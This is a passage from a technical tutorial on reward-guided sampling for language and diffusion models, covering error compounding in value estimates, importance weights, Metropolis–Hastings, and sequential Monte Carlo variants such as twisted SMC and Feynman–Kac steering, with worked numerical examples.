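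When the candidates are equally good, picking an overrated one does no harm in itself, but its score gives a false impression of progress. When they differ, part of the top scorer's apparent advantage is real. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and its score is too high by the same amount.

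Sampling in proportion to V̂ reduces this effect. If log V̂ has a normal error with standard deviation 0.1 (roughly 10% error in V̂), the top-scoring of 16 candidates is overrated by about 19%, compared with about 1% for a candidate drawn in proportion to V̂ from a large set.

The bias compounds when V̂ has the same error at every step. In the three-letter example, V̂ is always slightly higher for *a* than for *b*, so a sampler that drew 16 letters at each step and kept the one with the highest value would write *a* more than 99.8% of the time. The same error shifts the choice only from 50% to 52.4% in a sampler that doesn't take the maximum.

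The bracket experiment of Rohatgi and colleagues gives some evidence that picking the top score has both a benefit and a drawback. They gave the language model a kind of opening that was rare in its training data and that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. They drew 3,000 completions with each method, using a value network trained on 10,000 rollouts. The table shows the results when the sampler drew several candidates for each token and kept the one with the highest V̂.

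| Candidates per token | Correct completions | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.1% | 109 |
| 4 | 86.8% | 79 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 18 |
| 16 | 96.4% | 3 |
| 32 | 92.6% | 1 |

Accuracy rises as the number of candidates increases to eight, then falls, and the correct answers lose almost all their variety. Overrated tokens are a plausible cause of the fall, since a wider search is more likely to find them, but Rohatgi and colleagues do not explain it. The result comes from a single opening.

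The uncorrected guided sampler completed the same opening correctly 58% of the time and produced 132 different correct completions, so an imperfect V̂ raised the success rate about twentyfold. An average error rate of about 3% per token over 17 tokens is enough to account for the 42% of completions that failed.

### Steering into unfamiliar territory

Training rollouts from the base model may also lack the prefixes that steering leads to. Errors on those prefixes can do great harm but barely affect the average error over ordinary rollouts.

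Suppose a group of prefixes appears once in a thousand texts from the base model but has 500 times the average value, so its probability under the target is 1/2. Let V̂ be too low by a factor of ten on this group and exact everywhere else. V*/V̂ averages only 1.009 over the base model's prefixes, so V̂ would look accurate in a test on ordinary rollouts. But the guided sampler reaches the group 9% of the time instead of 50%. If V̂ were ten times too high instead, the sampler would reach the group 91% of the time.

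Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, with or without correction, can guarantee useful sampling if V̂ is accurate only on average over the base model's prefixes. The same holds for a bound on the difference V̂ − V*, or on the mean squared error of the soft value. Their positive results require accuracy on average over the target's prefixes, which is harder to check without samples from the target.

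Mistakes can also lead the sampler to prefixes that are rare under both the base model and the target, where V̂ may be even less accurate. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to such a prefix and the sampler never recovers, only 13% of texts will avoid them for 200 steps. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy an expert's actions, have long worried about similar compounding. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the idea that long sequences amplify learning errors as folklore in several branches of machine learning.

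### Errors in the denoiser itself

Diffusion models have a further source of error, even without steering. The network only approximates the score ∇ log p_t(z) from Tweedie's formula, so its samples differ somewhat from its training data. In *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026) study how these errors accumulate.

The usual analysis sums three errors. The first arises because generation starts from pure noise, which the noising process never quite reaches. The second comes from approximating a continuous process with finitely many steps. The third comes from the learned score, whose root-mean-square error ε contributes a total variation distance of about ε√T.

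T here is the total diffusion time, not the number of steps. Since the starting error shrinks like e^(−T), T only needs to be about log(d/ε), where d is the number of dimensions. For a million dimensions and ε = 0.01, this logarithm is about 18 and its square root is about 4. More denoising steps reduce the second error without increasing the third, but a longer text always requires more decisions.

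Giapitzakis and colleagues show that even √T can overestimate the error. The usual analysis compares whole paths, so it doesn't account for later denoising washing out early errors. The size of this effect depends on the Poincaré constant C of the data, which is the largest possible ratio between the variance of a smooth quantity and its mean squared slope. C is moderate for a single compact cloud of data and very large for well-separated clusters. The new bound replaces ε√T with ε√(1 + log(1 + C)), plus a term ε²T that is small when ε is small. This is possible because noise quickly merges clusters, so the result is sensitive mainly to errors made in roughly the last log C units of diffusion time. They also prove that no method working from the same imperfect scores can in general avoid the dependence on log C.

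Autoregressive text has no such fading, because every token stays in the result.

The analysis predicts that when data form separated clusters, a generator will accurately reproduce features whose average is the same in every cluster, but can get the clusters' shares wrong. For example, it could draw convincing cats and dogs but too many dogs. Giapitzakis and colleagues connect this to reports that image models produce realistic pictures but in skewed class proportions. They add that changes in the prompts between training and testing may explain much of one such finding.

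In continuous time, the noisy version of the target has the score ∇ log p_t(z) + ∇ log V*(z), so an error in the gradient of log V̂ affects the sampler in the same way as an error in the learned score. But developers can train the score on a huge collection of real images, whereas V̂ needs to be accurate on noisy states from the target, for which there may be few or no examples.

Weights computed from the product formula can correct only the errors in V̂, not the denoising errors, because the base model's probabilities cancel in that formula. The base model p is the generator as it is, including its denoising errors, and the target is a reweighting of p. If a generator draws too many dogs, sampling perfectly from the target reproduces that excess unless the reward counteracts it.

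## Importance weights on complete samples

The uncorrected guided sampler writes some texts too often and others too rarely, and the product formula from the previous section gives the correcting factor for each text. Importance sampling puts such factors to use. It draws N complete samples from any convenient distribution q, known as the proposal, and gives each one the importance weight

w(x) = p(x)φ(x) / q(x).

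*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which the base model writes three random bits and the target keeps only strings with exactly one 1, so 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. If the proposal only blocks bits that make a valid string impossible, it picks the first bit at random, since both values can still lead to a valid string. It therefore writes 100 half the time, and 001 and 010 a quarter of the time each. The base model gives every string probability 1/8, so the weights are (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2 for 001 and 010, and (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4 for 100. Multiplying each string's frequency by its weight gives 1/8 for all three.

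The average of the weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, which is 3/8 here. To estimate the average of a quantity f(x) under the target, one divides the sum of w(x)f(x) over the N samples by the sum of their weights. To get a single sample, one picks among the N with probability proportional to weight. These last two procedures depend only on the ratios between weights, so neither requires knowing Z.

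Normalising the weights introduces a bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The correct probability of picking 100 is 1/3. With N = 1, the only sample is always chosen, so the probability is 1/2, as in the proposal. It falls to 0.417 with two samples, 0.349 with ten and 0.335 with a hundred. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that it vanishes for language models in general as N goes to infinity.

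### What the weights require and what they fix

The weight needs the ratio p(x)/q(x). If the base model is its own proposal, this ratio is 1 and the weight is simply φ(x). If the proposal is a different model, or the same model with a better prompt, both have to score the finished text. For the guided sampler, the base model's probabilities cancel and leave

w(x) = A(x₀) × A(x₁)/V̂(x₁) × … × A(x_{H−1})/V̂(x_{H−1}),

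which is A(x₀) divided by the product of the local errors. Each A is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the network behind V̂ should return values for all possible next tokens in one pass. Zhao and colleagues build theirs this way. The exact tilt φ may come from a separate reward model, which would have to score every possible last token. They therefore choose the last token with an approximation of φ and correct for that with one extra factor, which takes a single call to the reward model.

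The same correction works for other samplers that normalise at every token. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies the next-token probabilities given several separate chains of reasoning, then divides the products by their sum so that they add up to 1. The correction multiplies these sums back in. The paper uses this slower, corrected version to check how accurate the token-by-token approximation is.

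In diffusion, p(x) can't be computed because it is a sum over all the paths that end at x. *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) has this problem when it compares one finished sample with another. Weights on whole paths avoid the problem because the probability of each step is known.

If φ is exact on finished samples, the weights remove the effect of every intermediate error in V̂ as N grows. They can't correct a wrong φ, and no number of samples will correct for a proposal that gives zero probability to something the target allows. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) calls this a "false zero". The earlier rollout estimate that returned 0 after a hundred failures would cause one, and so could a proposal that draws only from the ten most probable tokens.

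### Weights on long texts

Even with a valid proposal, a few samples can carry nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), for example, monitors during generation. It is N when all weights are equal and close to 1 when a single weight dominates. For large N it is about N/(1 + v), where v is the relative variance of the weights (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the three-bit example v is 1/9, so a hundred samples are worth about 90.

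Importance weights vary more as samples get longer. Suppose each step multiplies the weight by an independent factor with relative variance 0.05, so that a typical factor is off by about 22%. Then 1 + v is 1.05^H after H steps. That is 131 after 100 steps, so 1,000 samples have an effective size of about 8. After 200 steps it is about 17,000, and the formula gives an effective size of 0.06. The actual effective size can't fall below 1, so this impossible value means that most of the variance comes from rare samples with large weights, which 1,000 draws will usually not contain.

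Importance weights work for longer texts when the errors in V̂ are smaller. In the three-letter example, where V̂ is 10% too high after every a, each factor has a relative variance of 0.0023. A thousand texts of 1,000 letters then have an effective size of about 100. This is enough to remove most of the error of the uncorrected sampler, whose total variation distance from the target was 0.55. If the texts have 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them are far too few.

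*Power-SMC* (2026) likewise warns that weighting whole long sequences at once produces weights with extremely high variance. *GrammarRL* (2026) drew ten texts per prompt from a grammar-constrained sampler, then multiplied the weights that correct for the grammar constraint by a score of the finished text that takes a lot of compute. On long abstracts, the logarithms of these scores had magnitudes of up to a few hundred, and a difference of only 5 makes one text weigh 148 times as much as another. Importance sampling then behaved much like picking the text with the highest score, though it did better than that method on two of three tasks.

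### How many samples are enough

The variance is a pessimistic guide. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly

exp( KL(π ‖ q) ).

A typical sample from the target π is about exp(KL) times less likely under the proposal q, so it takes about exp(KL) draws to find such samples. This estimate is precise only on a logarithmic scale. If log(π/q) varies by about s among target samples, exp(KL + a few s) draws are enough, but exp(KL − a few s) are too few.

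In one of their examples, the proposal in effect generates 100 fair bits, and the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2, which gives an estimate of about 3,700 draws, whereas the estimate based on the variance is 2.8 million. The table compares the same two estimates for step factors with relative variance 0.05, assuming that their logarithms are normally distributed. The last column gives the share of the target's probability on samples with weights larger than the largest weight typically found in 1,000 draws.

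| Steps | Effective size of 1,000 samples, by the formula | exp(KL) | Share of the target out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 3.4 | 5% |
| 100 | 7.6 | 11 | 16% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 131 | 47% |
| 400 | 0.000003 | 17,000 | 89% |

At 200 steps, 1,000 samples still carry some information, but they typically miss nearly half of the target, so any estimate from them is unreliable.

For the guided sampler, the earlier bound on each step's divergence shows how accurate V̂ must be to keep exp(KL) small. The resulting bound on exp(KL) grows exponentially with the number of tokens, but much more slowly when V̂ is accurate. If global errors stay within a factor of 1.1, the KL divergence is at most 0.0045 per step, so exp(KL) is at most about 10 for 500 tokens and 8,800 for 2,000 tokens. If they stay only within a factor of 2, the bound reaches 27 billion at 100 tokens.

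Estimating how often a feature occurs under the target takes more samples when the feature is rare. To get within a small fraction of the true frequency, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace π in the formula with the target restricted to samples with that feature. If those samples have typical weights, a feature found in 1% of target samples then takes about 100 times as many draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) looks for a single necessary and sufficient condition in this setting. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several measures of mismatch. KL divergence and the relative variance of the weights give sharper minimums than total variation distance.

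### When a good effective sample size misleads

A low effective sample size (ESS) is a reliable sign of trouble, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is good, because the ESS depends only on the samples drawn. In an extreme example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal picks a whole number from 1 to some large limit, say a million, with equal probability. The target puts just over half of its probability on the last number and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A thousand draws miss the last number 99.9% of the time. All the weights are then equal and the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, although the samples miss more than half of the target's probability. If the next draw hits the last number, the ESS drops to 1.002.

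Guided text can behave the same way. In the earlier example, where V̂ underrates a promising group of prefixes tenfold, the sampler reaches the group 9% of the time instead of 50%. Ten samples have a 39% chance of all missing the group, and if they do, their ESS is exactly 10.

Estimating the variance from the same draws is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest averaging the heaviest sample's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and trusting the result once this average is below, say, 1%. In the 100-bit example, this test showed that some samples were too small even though the estimated variance had made them look adequate. They point out that it also fails in the example with the single heavy number.

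A few exact samples from the target, for instance from slow rejection sampling, allow a better check. The average of log w is log Z − KL(q ‖ π) over the proposal's samples and log Z + KL(π ‖ q) over the target's, so the two averages bound log Z from below and above. If the proposal never finds a region where the weights are large, exact samples can still land there and raise the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues use the gap between bounds of this kind to measure how far a sampler is from its target.

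### Accepting or rejecting whole trajectories

The same weights can drive a method that keeps only one sample at a time. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm starts with one complete trajectory x, draws a fresh one y from the proposal, and switches to y with probability

min( 1, w(y)/w(x) ).

Otherwise it keeps x, and then it repeats. A heavier trajectory always replaces a lighter one, and a lighter one sometimes replaces a heavier one. To see why this leads to the target, suppose x already follows π. The probability of being at x and switching to y is

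π(x) · q(y) · min( 1, w(y)/w(x) ) = q(x) · q(y) · min( w(x), w(y) ) / Z.

The right-hand side doesn't change when x and y trade places, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays at π.

In the simplest case, the base model proposes the samples, and each sample's weight is the tilt, exp(reward/β). *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) describes this case for the starting noise of an image generator. A fresh noise sample replaces the current one with probability exp((new reward − old reward)/β), capped at 1.

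In the three-bit example, the chain starts at 100 with probability 1/2. The probability of being at 100 falls to 0.375 after one proposal, 0.344 after two and 0.336 after three, so each proposal divides the error by four. Picking one of four weighted samples uses as many trajectories as the chain with three proposals, but gives 0.373. In this example, the Metropolis–Hastings error falls exponentially with the number of trajectories N, while the error from normalised weights falls only like 1/N.

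The chain's rate of convergence depends on how uneven the weights can be. Zhu and Lu show that if local errors stay within a factor of 1 + ε over H steps, each proposal multiplies the total variation distance from the target by at most 1 − (1 + ε)^(−2H). With 1% errors and 100 steps, 32 proposals bring the distance below 0.01 from any start. With 5% errors, the same guarantee takes about 80,000 proposals. Like the effective sample size, the chain's acceptance rate doesn't reflect large weights that haven't been sampled yet. In the example above, the chain accepts every proposal and appears to work perfectly until it first draws the heavy number.

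### A pool of candidates at each step

When a step is a whole sentence, no sampler can compute A, because it would have to sum over all possible sentences. Zhu and Lu replace this sum with a pool. At each step the sampler draws M candidates from the base model, computes V̂ for each, and picks one with probability proportional to its V̂. The average of V̂ over the pool, Ā, takes the place of A in the weight:

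w = Ā₀ × Ā₁/V̂(x₁) × … × Ā_{H−1}/V̂(x_{H−1}).

The acceptance rule is exact even though each Ā is only an estimate of A, because the algorithm treats the full record of a run as its sample, including the candidates it did not pick. The probability of a record is the product, over steps, of the base model's probabilities for all M candidates times V̂(chosen)/(M · Ā). Zhu and Lu's target for records replaces V̂(chosen)/(M · Ā) with 1/M at each step and multiplies the whole product by φ of the finished text. Dividing this target by the record's probability gives exactly the weight above. Summing the target over all unused candidates leaves p(x)φ(x), so the finished texts have the right distribution.

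This holds for any pool size. With M = 1, each pool average equals the V̂ of the only candidate, so everything cancels except φ, and the method reduces to proposals from the base model. A larger pool improves the proposals and speeds up convergence, but the chain still converges to the same distribution. The algorithm must store the current trajectory's weight as computed from its original pools, because the proof applies to the trajectory together with those pools.

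Zhu and Lu also analyse a version that draws each step almost exactly by rejection and estimates A separately for the acceptance rule. Errors in the estimated acceptance probability add up over the proposals, so this version's computation grows like 1/δ² for a target distance δ, compared with log(1/δ) for the pool version.

The runtime guarantee for the pool version requires strong assumptions. V̂ must not change by more than a factor of L in one step, so it can never be zero. This rules out a target that keeps only correct answers, so wrong answers must get at least a small positive tilt. Local errors must be at most of order 1/H at every prefix, not just on average. The pool averages must also be accurate to order 1/H, which takes about L · H² candidates per step. The guarantee applies only when all the averages are this accurate, which happens with high probability. The total computation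 is then of order L · H³, up to logarithmic factors.

For 20 sentences and L = 3, that means on the order of 1,200 candidates per sentence, so a single proposal requires generating as much text as 1,200 complete drafts. Smaller pools may well be enough in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case. But the rule is still applied only to finished trajectories, and a rejection discards all of a trajectory's steps, including the good ones.

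## Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance weights and the acceptance rule are both applied only after samples are finished, so a hopeless start uses as much computation as a promising one. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the same weights while the samples are still being generated. It extends N partial samples, or particles, in parallel, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. Engineers have long used the method under the name particle filtering, for example to locate a robot from its sensor readings.

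### The algorithm

The sampler needs the base model p, a positive value estimate V̂, the exact tilt φ and a proposal q from which it draws next steps. The simplest proposal is the base model. Each round has three steps.

1. Extend: draw a next step for every particle from q.
2. Weight: give a particle that moved from x_h to x_{h+1} the weight

   w = p(x_{h+1} | x_h) / q(x_{h+1} | x_h) × V̂(x_{h+1}) / V̂(x_h).

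3. Resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. The new particles all start the next round with equal weights.

In the last round, φ(x_H) replaces V̂(x_H), and the sampler picks one finished particle with probability proportional to its final weight. Zhao and colleagues describe this procedure for text, and Uehara and colleagues for diffusion.

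Here is one round with four equally weighted particles and the base model as the proposal, so that the first ratio is 1.

| Particle | V̂ before | V̂ after | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

The effective sample size is 4²/5.5, or about 2.9 out of 4.

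Particles 1 and 3 end the round with the same estimate, but particle 1 gets twice as many copies because its previous estimate was half as high. Equally weighted particles represent the distribution proportional to p · V̂, in which partial samples with high estimates are already more common than under the base model. A particle with a previous estimate of 0.2 therefore represents 1/0.2 = 5 units of base-model probability, and one with a previous estimate of 0.4 represents only 2.5. Multiplying these units by the new estimates gives 5 · 0.4 = 2 for particle 1 and 2.5 · 0.4 = 1 for particle 3, which are the weights in the table. Weighting by the new V̂ alone would count particle 3's estimate of 0.4 twice, because particles with that estimate were already more common.

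### How later weights undo an early mistake

Multiplying the weights along one particle's history makes every intermediate estimate cancel, since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. What remains is

p(path)/q(path) × φ(x_H)/V̂(x₀),

which is the importance weight of the whole path, up to a constant. An estimate that is three times too high triples a particle's weight in one round and divides it by three when the estimate comes back down.

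Suppose the base model writes two openings, A and B, equally often, and every finished text has a tilt of 0.3. The true value is then 0.3 everywhere, and half of the target's texts begin with A. Suppose also that V̂ is exact except that V̂(A) = 0.9. With many particles, 75% begin with A after the first resampling. One token later the estimate is back at 0.3, so particles that began with A get weight 1/3 and the others get weight 1, and the next resampling restores the even split. The uncorrected guided sampler would still begin 75% of its texts with A.

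This correction works only if some particles that begin with B survive the first resampling. With four particles, there is a 36% chance that none do. The four-particle sampler returns a text that begins with B about 44% of the time. In this case it does worse than a single draw from the base model, which would begin with B the correct 50% of the time.

### What more particles guarantee

As N grows, the distribution of the returned sample converges to the target for any positive V̂, as long as φ is exact on finished samples and the proposal can produce every sample that has positive probability under the target. Ekström Kelvinius and Lindsten (2024) explain in *Discriminator Guidance for Autoregressive Diffusion Models* that this is because the algorithm corrects errors in its intermediate distributions as it moves from each one to the next, so only the final distribution has to be correct.

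Their application generates molecules by filling in atoms and bonds one at a time in random order. Their V̂ is a discriminator's odds, as in density-ratio classification, with real molecules as the target. They expected the discriminator to be more accurate on nearly complete molecules, and later corrections help most when that is true. The condition on the last distribution still applies, so if the discriminator misjudges complete molecules, adding particles only brings the sampler closer to the wrong target.

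SMC also estimates Z. The estimate is V̂(x₀) multiplied by the average weight from every round (1 in the four-particle round above). According to Zhao and colleagues, it is unbiased for every N and every positive V̂. But it can vary enormously from run to run, and an unbiased estimate of Z doesn't mean that the returned sample follows the target.

With N = 1, the weights have no effect because there is only one particle. The sampler returns a draw from the proposal, which is either the base model or, if the proposal uses V̂, the uncorrected guided sampler. Ekström Kelvinius and Lindsten argue from this that even a small N can improve on the corresponding baseline. It often does, but the example with the openings A and B shows that improvement is not guaranteed. How quickly the error falls with N depends mainly on the step coverage and the accuracy of V̂.

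### Twists for text, potentials for diffusion

Zhao and colleagues call this method twisted SMC. Earlier SMC methods for language models scored a prefix using only the text so far or a few tokens ahead, whereas a twist scores it by how the complete text is likely to turn out.

For diffusion, the most widely used version is Feynman–Kac steering, which takes its name from a formula for averages over random paths that collect weights along the way. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, replace the ratio of estimates by a more general factor, the potential G_h, which may depend on the whole path so far. They impose a single condition:

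G₀ · G₁ · … · G_H = exp(r(x_H)/β).

Many sets of potentials meet this condition, and all of them lead to the same target as N grows. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025), which adapts the method to flow matching, notes that they differ in how fast they converge to it.

Three potentials are common. Let r̂(x_h) be an estimate of the final reward, such as the reward of the predicted clean image x̂. The difference potential is exp((r̂(x_h) − r̂(x_{h−1}))/β), the usual ratio with V̂ = exp(r̂/β). The maximum potential replaces the difference with the highest estimate so far, and the sum potential replaces it with the sum of all estimates so far. With the last two, the final potential has to cancel the earlier ones by dividing by their product.

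The table shows one particle whose estimated reward is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 at three checks and whose final reward is 0.5. Each entry divided by β is the exponent of the potential.

| Potential | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −2.1 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.1, the final factor is e⁻¹⁰ for the maximum potential and e⁻²¹ for the sum. Such factors can differ greatly between particles, so one or two particles may end up with nearly all the weight. Leaving out the final factor avoids this but changes the target to favour paths whose estimates were high early on.

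For someone who wants one good image, this may not matter. Singhal and colleagues illustrate their method with the highest-reward particle, not a weighted draw. When the sampler returns that particle, the potentials are search heuristics, and finding the best one takes experiments. The maximum potential doesn't lower a particle's weight when its estimated reward dips temporarily, while the difference potential raises the weight only while the estimate is rising.

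### When and how to resample

Resampling focuses computation on promising particles, but it also adds noise. In the four-particle round, particle 3 has exactly the average weight, yet four independent draws miss it 32% of the time. Even particle 1, with half the total weight, disappears 6% of the time.

One remedy is to resample less often. Uehara et al., and Ekström Kelvinius and Lindsten, resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, commonly half of N. In the example, the effective sample size of 2.9 is above the threshold of 2, so the particles would keep their weights of 2, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the next round's weights would multiply these. If the sampler never resamples, this is ordinary importance sampling.

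A fixed schedule also saves computation when the sampler draws its steps from the base model. The intermediate estimates between two resampling points cancel, so the sampler needs V̂ only at the resampling points. An image sampler that takes 100 denoising steps and resamples every 20 computes its estimates about five times instead of 100. The saving is important when each estimate requires decoding an image and running a large reward model.

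The other remedy is to draw the copies less randomly. Systematic resampling lays the particles' shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1, places N evenly spaced points on the line, and shifts them all by the same random amount. Each particle gets one copy for every point that lands in its share. In the example, particle 1 always gets two copies, particle 3 always gets one, and the remaining copy goes to particle 2 or particle 4 with equal chance. The expected numbers of copies are the same as before, so this reduces noise without adding bias.

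No resampling scheme helps if the copies can't develop differently. A deterministic image sampler turns two copies of the same noisy state into the same picture, so it needs added randomness after each resampling.

Tempering reduces the influence of V̂ on the weights early in sampling. The sampler uses V̂ raised to a power that grows from near 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The powers of V̂ still cancel along a path, so the target remains the same. At β = 0.1, a rise of 0.3 in the estimated reward gives a weight of e³, or about 20, without tempering. With the power held at 0.2, the weight is only 1.8. Tempering suits diffusion, where early estimates are poor, but it also lets particles that really are bad survive longer. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) combines SMC with tempering and reports rewards that match or exceed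 those of fine-tuned models, without the usual loss of variety.

### Proposals that look ahead

When the base model proposes the steps, SMC uses V̂ only afterward, to sort good steps from bad. If good steps are rare, most particles are wasted, even when the estimates are perfect. In the two-token example, the true values give uneven weights of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for A and 0.5/0.3 = 5/3 for B.

A proposal can also use V̂ to choose each step. If q picks steps in proportion to p · V̂, as the uncorrected guided sampler does, the weight becomes A(x_h)/V̂(x_h), where A(x_h) is again the average of V̂ one step later. This weight doesn't depend on which step the sampler drew, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no other proposal gives a one-step weight with lower variance. If V̂ = V*, every weight is 1. Otherwise, the weight is the reciprocal of the local error, so resampling corrects only the errors in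 V̂.

The sampler can compute this weight before it draws the step, so it can also resample first and extend the particles afterwards. Copies of a particle then get separate draws for the next step, whereas in the usual order they would share the same one. Ekström Kelvinius and Lindsten call this version fully adapted.

Golowich and colleagues distinguish two ways to improve SMC. A better V̂ brings the intermediate distributions closer to the target's distribution over partial samples. A better proposal lowers the step coverage, because it gives more probability to the steps that are likely under the target.

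In continuous diffusion, no sampler can compute A exactly, but gradients give an approximation. Let the base model draw the next state from a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², and let g be the gradient of log V̂. If log V̂ is close to a straight line over the range of one step, multiplying the normal density by V̂ gives another normal density with the same variance and mean m + σ²g. The sampler draws x from this shifted distribution, and the weight gets the factor

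p(x)/q(x) = exp( −g · (x − m) + σ²g²/2 ).

If log V̂ is exactly linear, this factor cancels the dependence of V̂(x) on x, so the weight is again the same for every draw. Where log V̂ curves, the weights vary between draws, and resampling corrects for the variation.

The Twisted Diffusion Sampler, an earlier method that Singhal and colleagues treat as a special case of their framework, uses proposals of this kind. It requires a differentiable reward and continuous states. However, the proposal and the weights can use different reward estimates. Uehara and colleagues suggest a rough differentiable model for the proposal and a more accurate non-differentiable one, such as a docking simulation, for the weights. They also list fine-tuned versions of the generator as possible proposals.

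### Learning the twist as the sampler runs

A sampler can also improve V̂ with its own particles. But the first particles come from a poor sampler, so one or two of them have nearly all the weight, and a network trained on those weights would mostly memorise those one or two particles.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, limit how far each update can go. Call the current sampler's distribution over paths P and the weight of a path w. They look for the distribution closest to the target, in KL divergence, among those within a KL divergence of ε from P. The solution is proportional to

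P(path) · w^τ,

with a power τ between 0 and 1 that depends on ε. At τ = 0 nothing changes, and at τ = 1 the update would jump straight to the target. With τ = 1/4, weights of 1 and 10,000 become 1 and 10. The method estimates τ from the sampled weights, trains the twist to make each path more probable in proportion to w^τ, and runs SMC again with the new twist as part of the proposal.

Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of the remaining weights never rises as τ increases. The proof covers the exact update, not a network trained on a handful of paths. It also requires positive potentials, so it does not apply to a tilt that assigns exactly zero to wrong answers.

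They tested the method on a small masked diffusion model for text, with three rounds of 16 paths. The goal was low perplexity, meaning text that another language model predicts well. The texts had a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman–Kac steering with 48 particles and 44.1 for best-of-48. The share of grammatically acceptable texts was also higher, at 0.73 against 0.39, but their reward included grammar and the Feynman–Kac baseline's did not, so this comparison isn't like for like.

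The gain was smaller for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two rounds of four images reached an average best reward of 0.979, against 0.930 for Feynman–Kac steering with eight particles and 0.945 for best-of-8. Best-of-8 produced what the prompt asked for more often, on 67% of a standard set of prompts against 60%. All three methods used eight paths, but this count excludes the computation for training the twist.

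### Choosing among several candidates

A proposal can use V̂ without gradients or a sum over all next steps by comparing a few candidates. In *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) draw M next states from the base model at each denoising step and continue from one picked with probability proportional to V̂. This is like the candidate pool of the previous section, but without an acceptance test.

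As M grows, soft value-based decoding approaches the uncorrected guided sampler, so errors in V̂ compound as before. A small M adds another error, because the candidates drawn from the base model may not include a good one. In the two-token example with exact values and M = 2, the sampler starts with B 67% of the time instead of 83%.

Li and colleagues recommend between 5 and 20 candidates. By default, they continue from the candidate with the highest value, so the method searches for high reward and no longer samples from the target. Running M candidates one after another makes generation take about M times as long as usual. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more memory.

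When several runs of soft value-based decoding proceed in parallel, each compares only its own candidates. A run that makes a bad choice early must continue from it, whereas SMC would replace that run with a copy of a better one. Uehara and colleagues nevertheless prefer soft value-based decoding when β is small and the aim is high reward, because SMC's particles can then collapse onto nearly identical samples. They consider the choice less clear for moderate β, where dropping bad particles can be an advantage.

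### Nested SMC and the missing normaliser

Nested SMC combines the two methods. Each of the N particles draws M candidates and keeps one in proportion to V̂. The particle's weight is the average V̂ of all its candidates, divided by the V̂ of the state they came from:

w = Ā(x_h)/V̂(x_h).

The average Ā(x_h) is an estimate of A(x_h), so nested SMC approximates the proposal with the lowest variance. The sampler then resamples the N particles with these weights. In the fully adapted version, it resamples the parents first and then chooses the candidates. A parent selected three times can pass on up to three different candidates instead of three copies of one.

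The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues contains an algorithm of this type, but its weight is Ā(x_h) alone. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth point out in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* that the division by the normaliser, V̂(x_h), is missing. Soft value-based decoding doesn't need this division because it compares candidates with the same parent, and so the same divisor, which may explain the omission. The division matters when resampling across particles, since the candidates then have different parents. The tutorial's algorithm for plain SMC includes it.

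Leaving it out can reverse the ranking of two particles:

| | Particle 1 | Particle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V̂ of the parent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average V̂ of its candidates | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correct weight | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Weight without the division | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without the division, the intermediate estimates no longer cancel. Every round multiplies in a new V̂ and never takes the old one out, so the finished paths approach a distribution proportional to

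p(path) · V̂(x₁) · V̂(x₂) · … · V̂(x_{H−1}) · φ(x_H).

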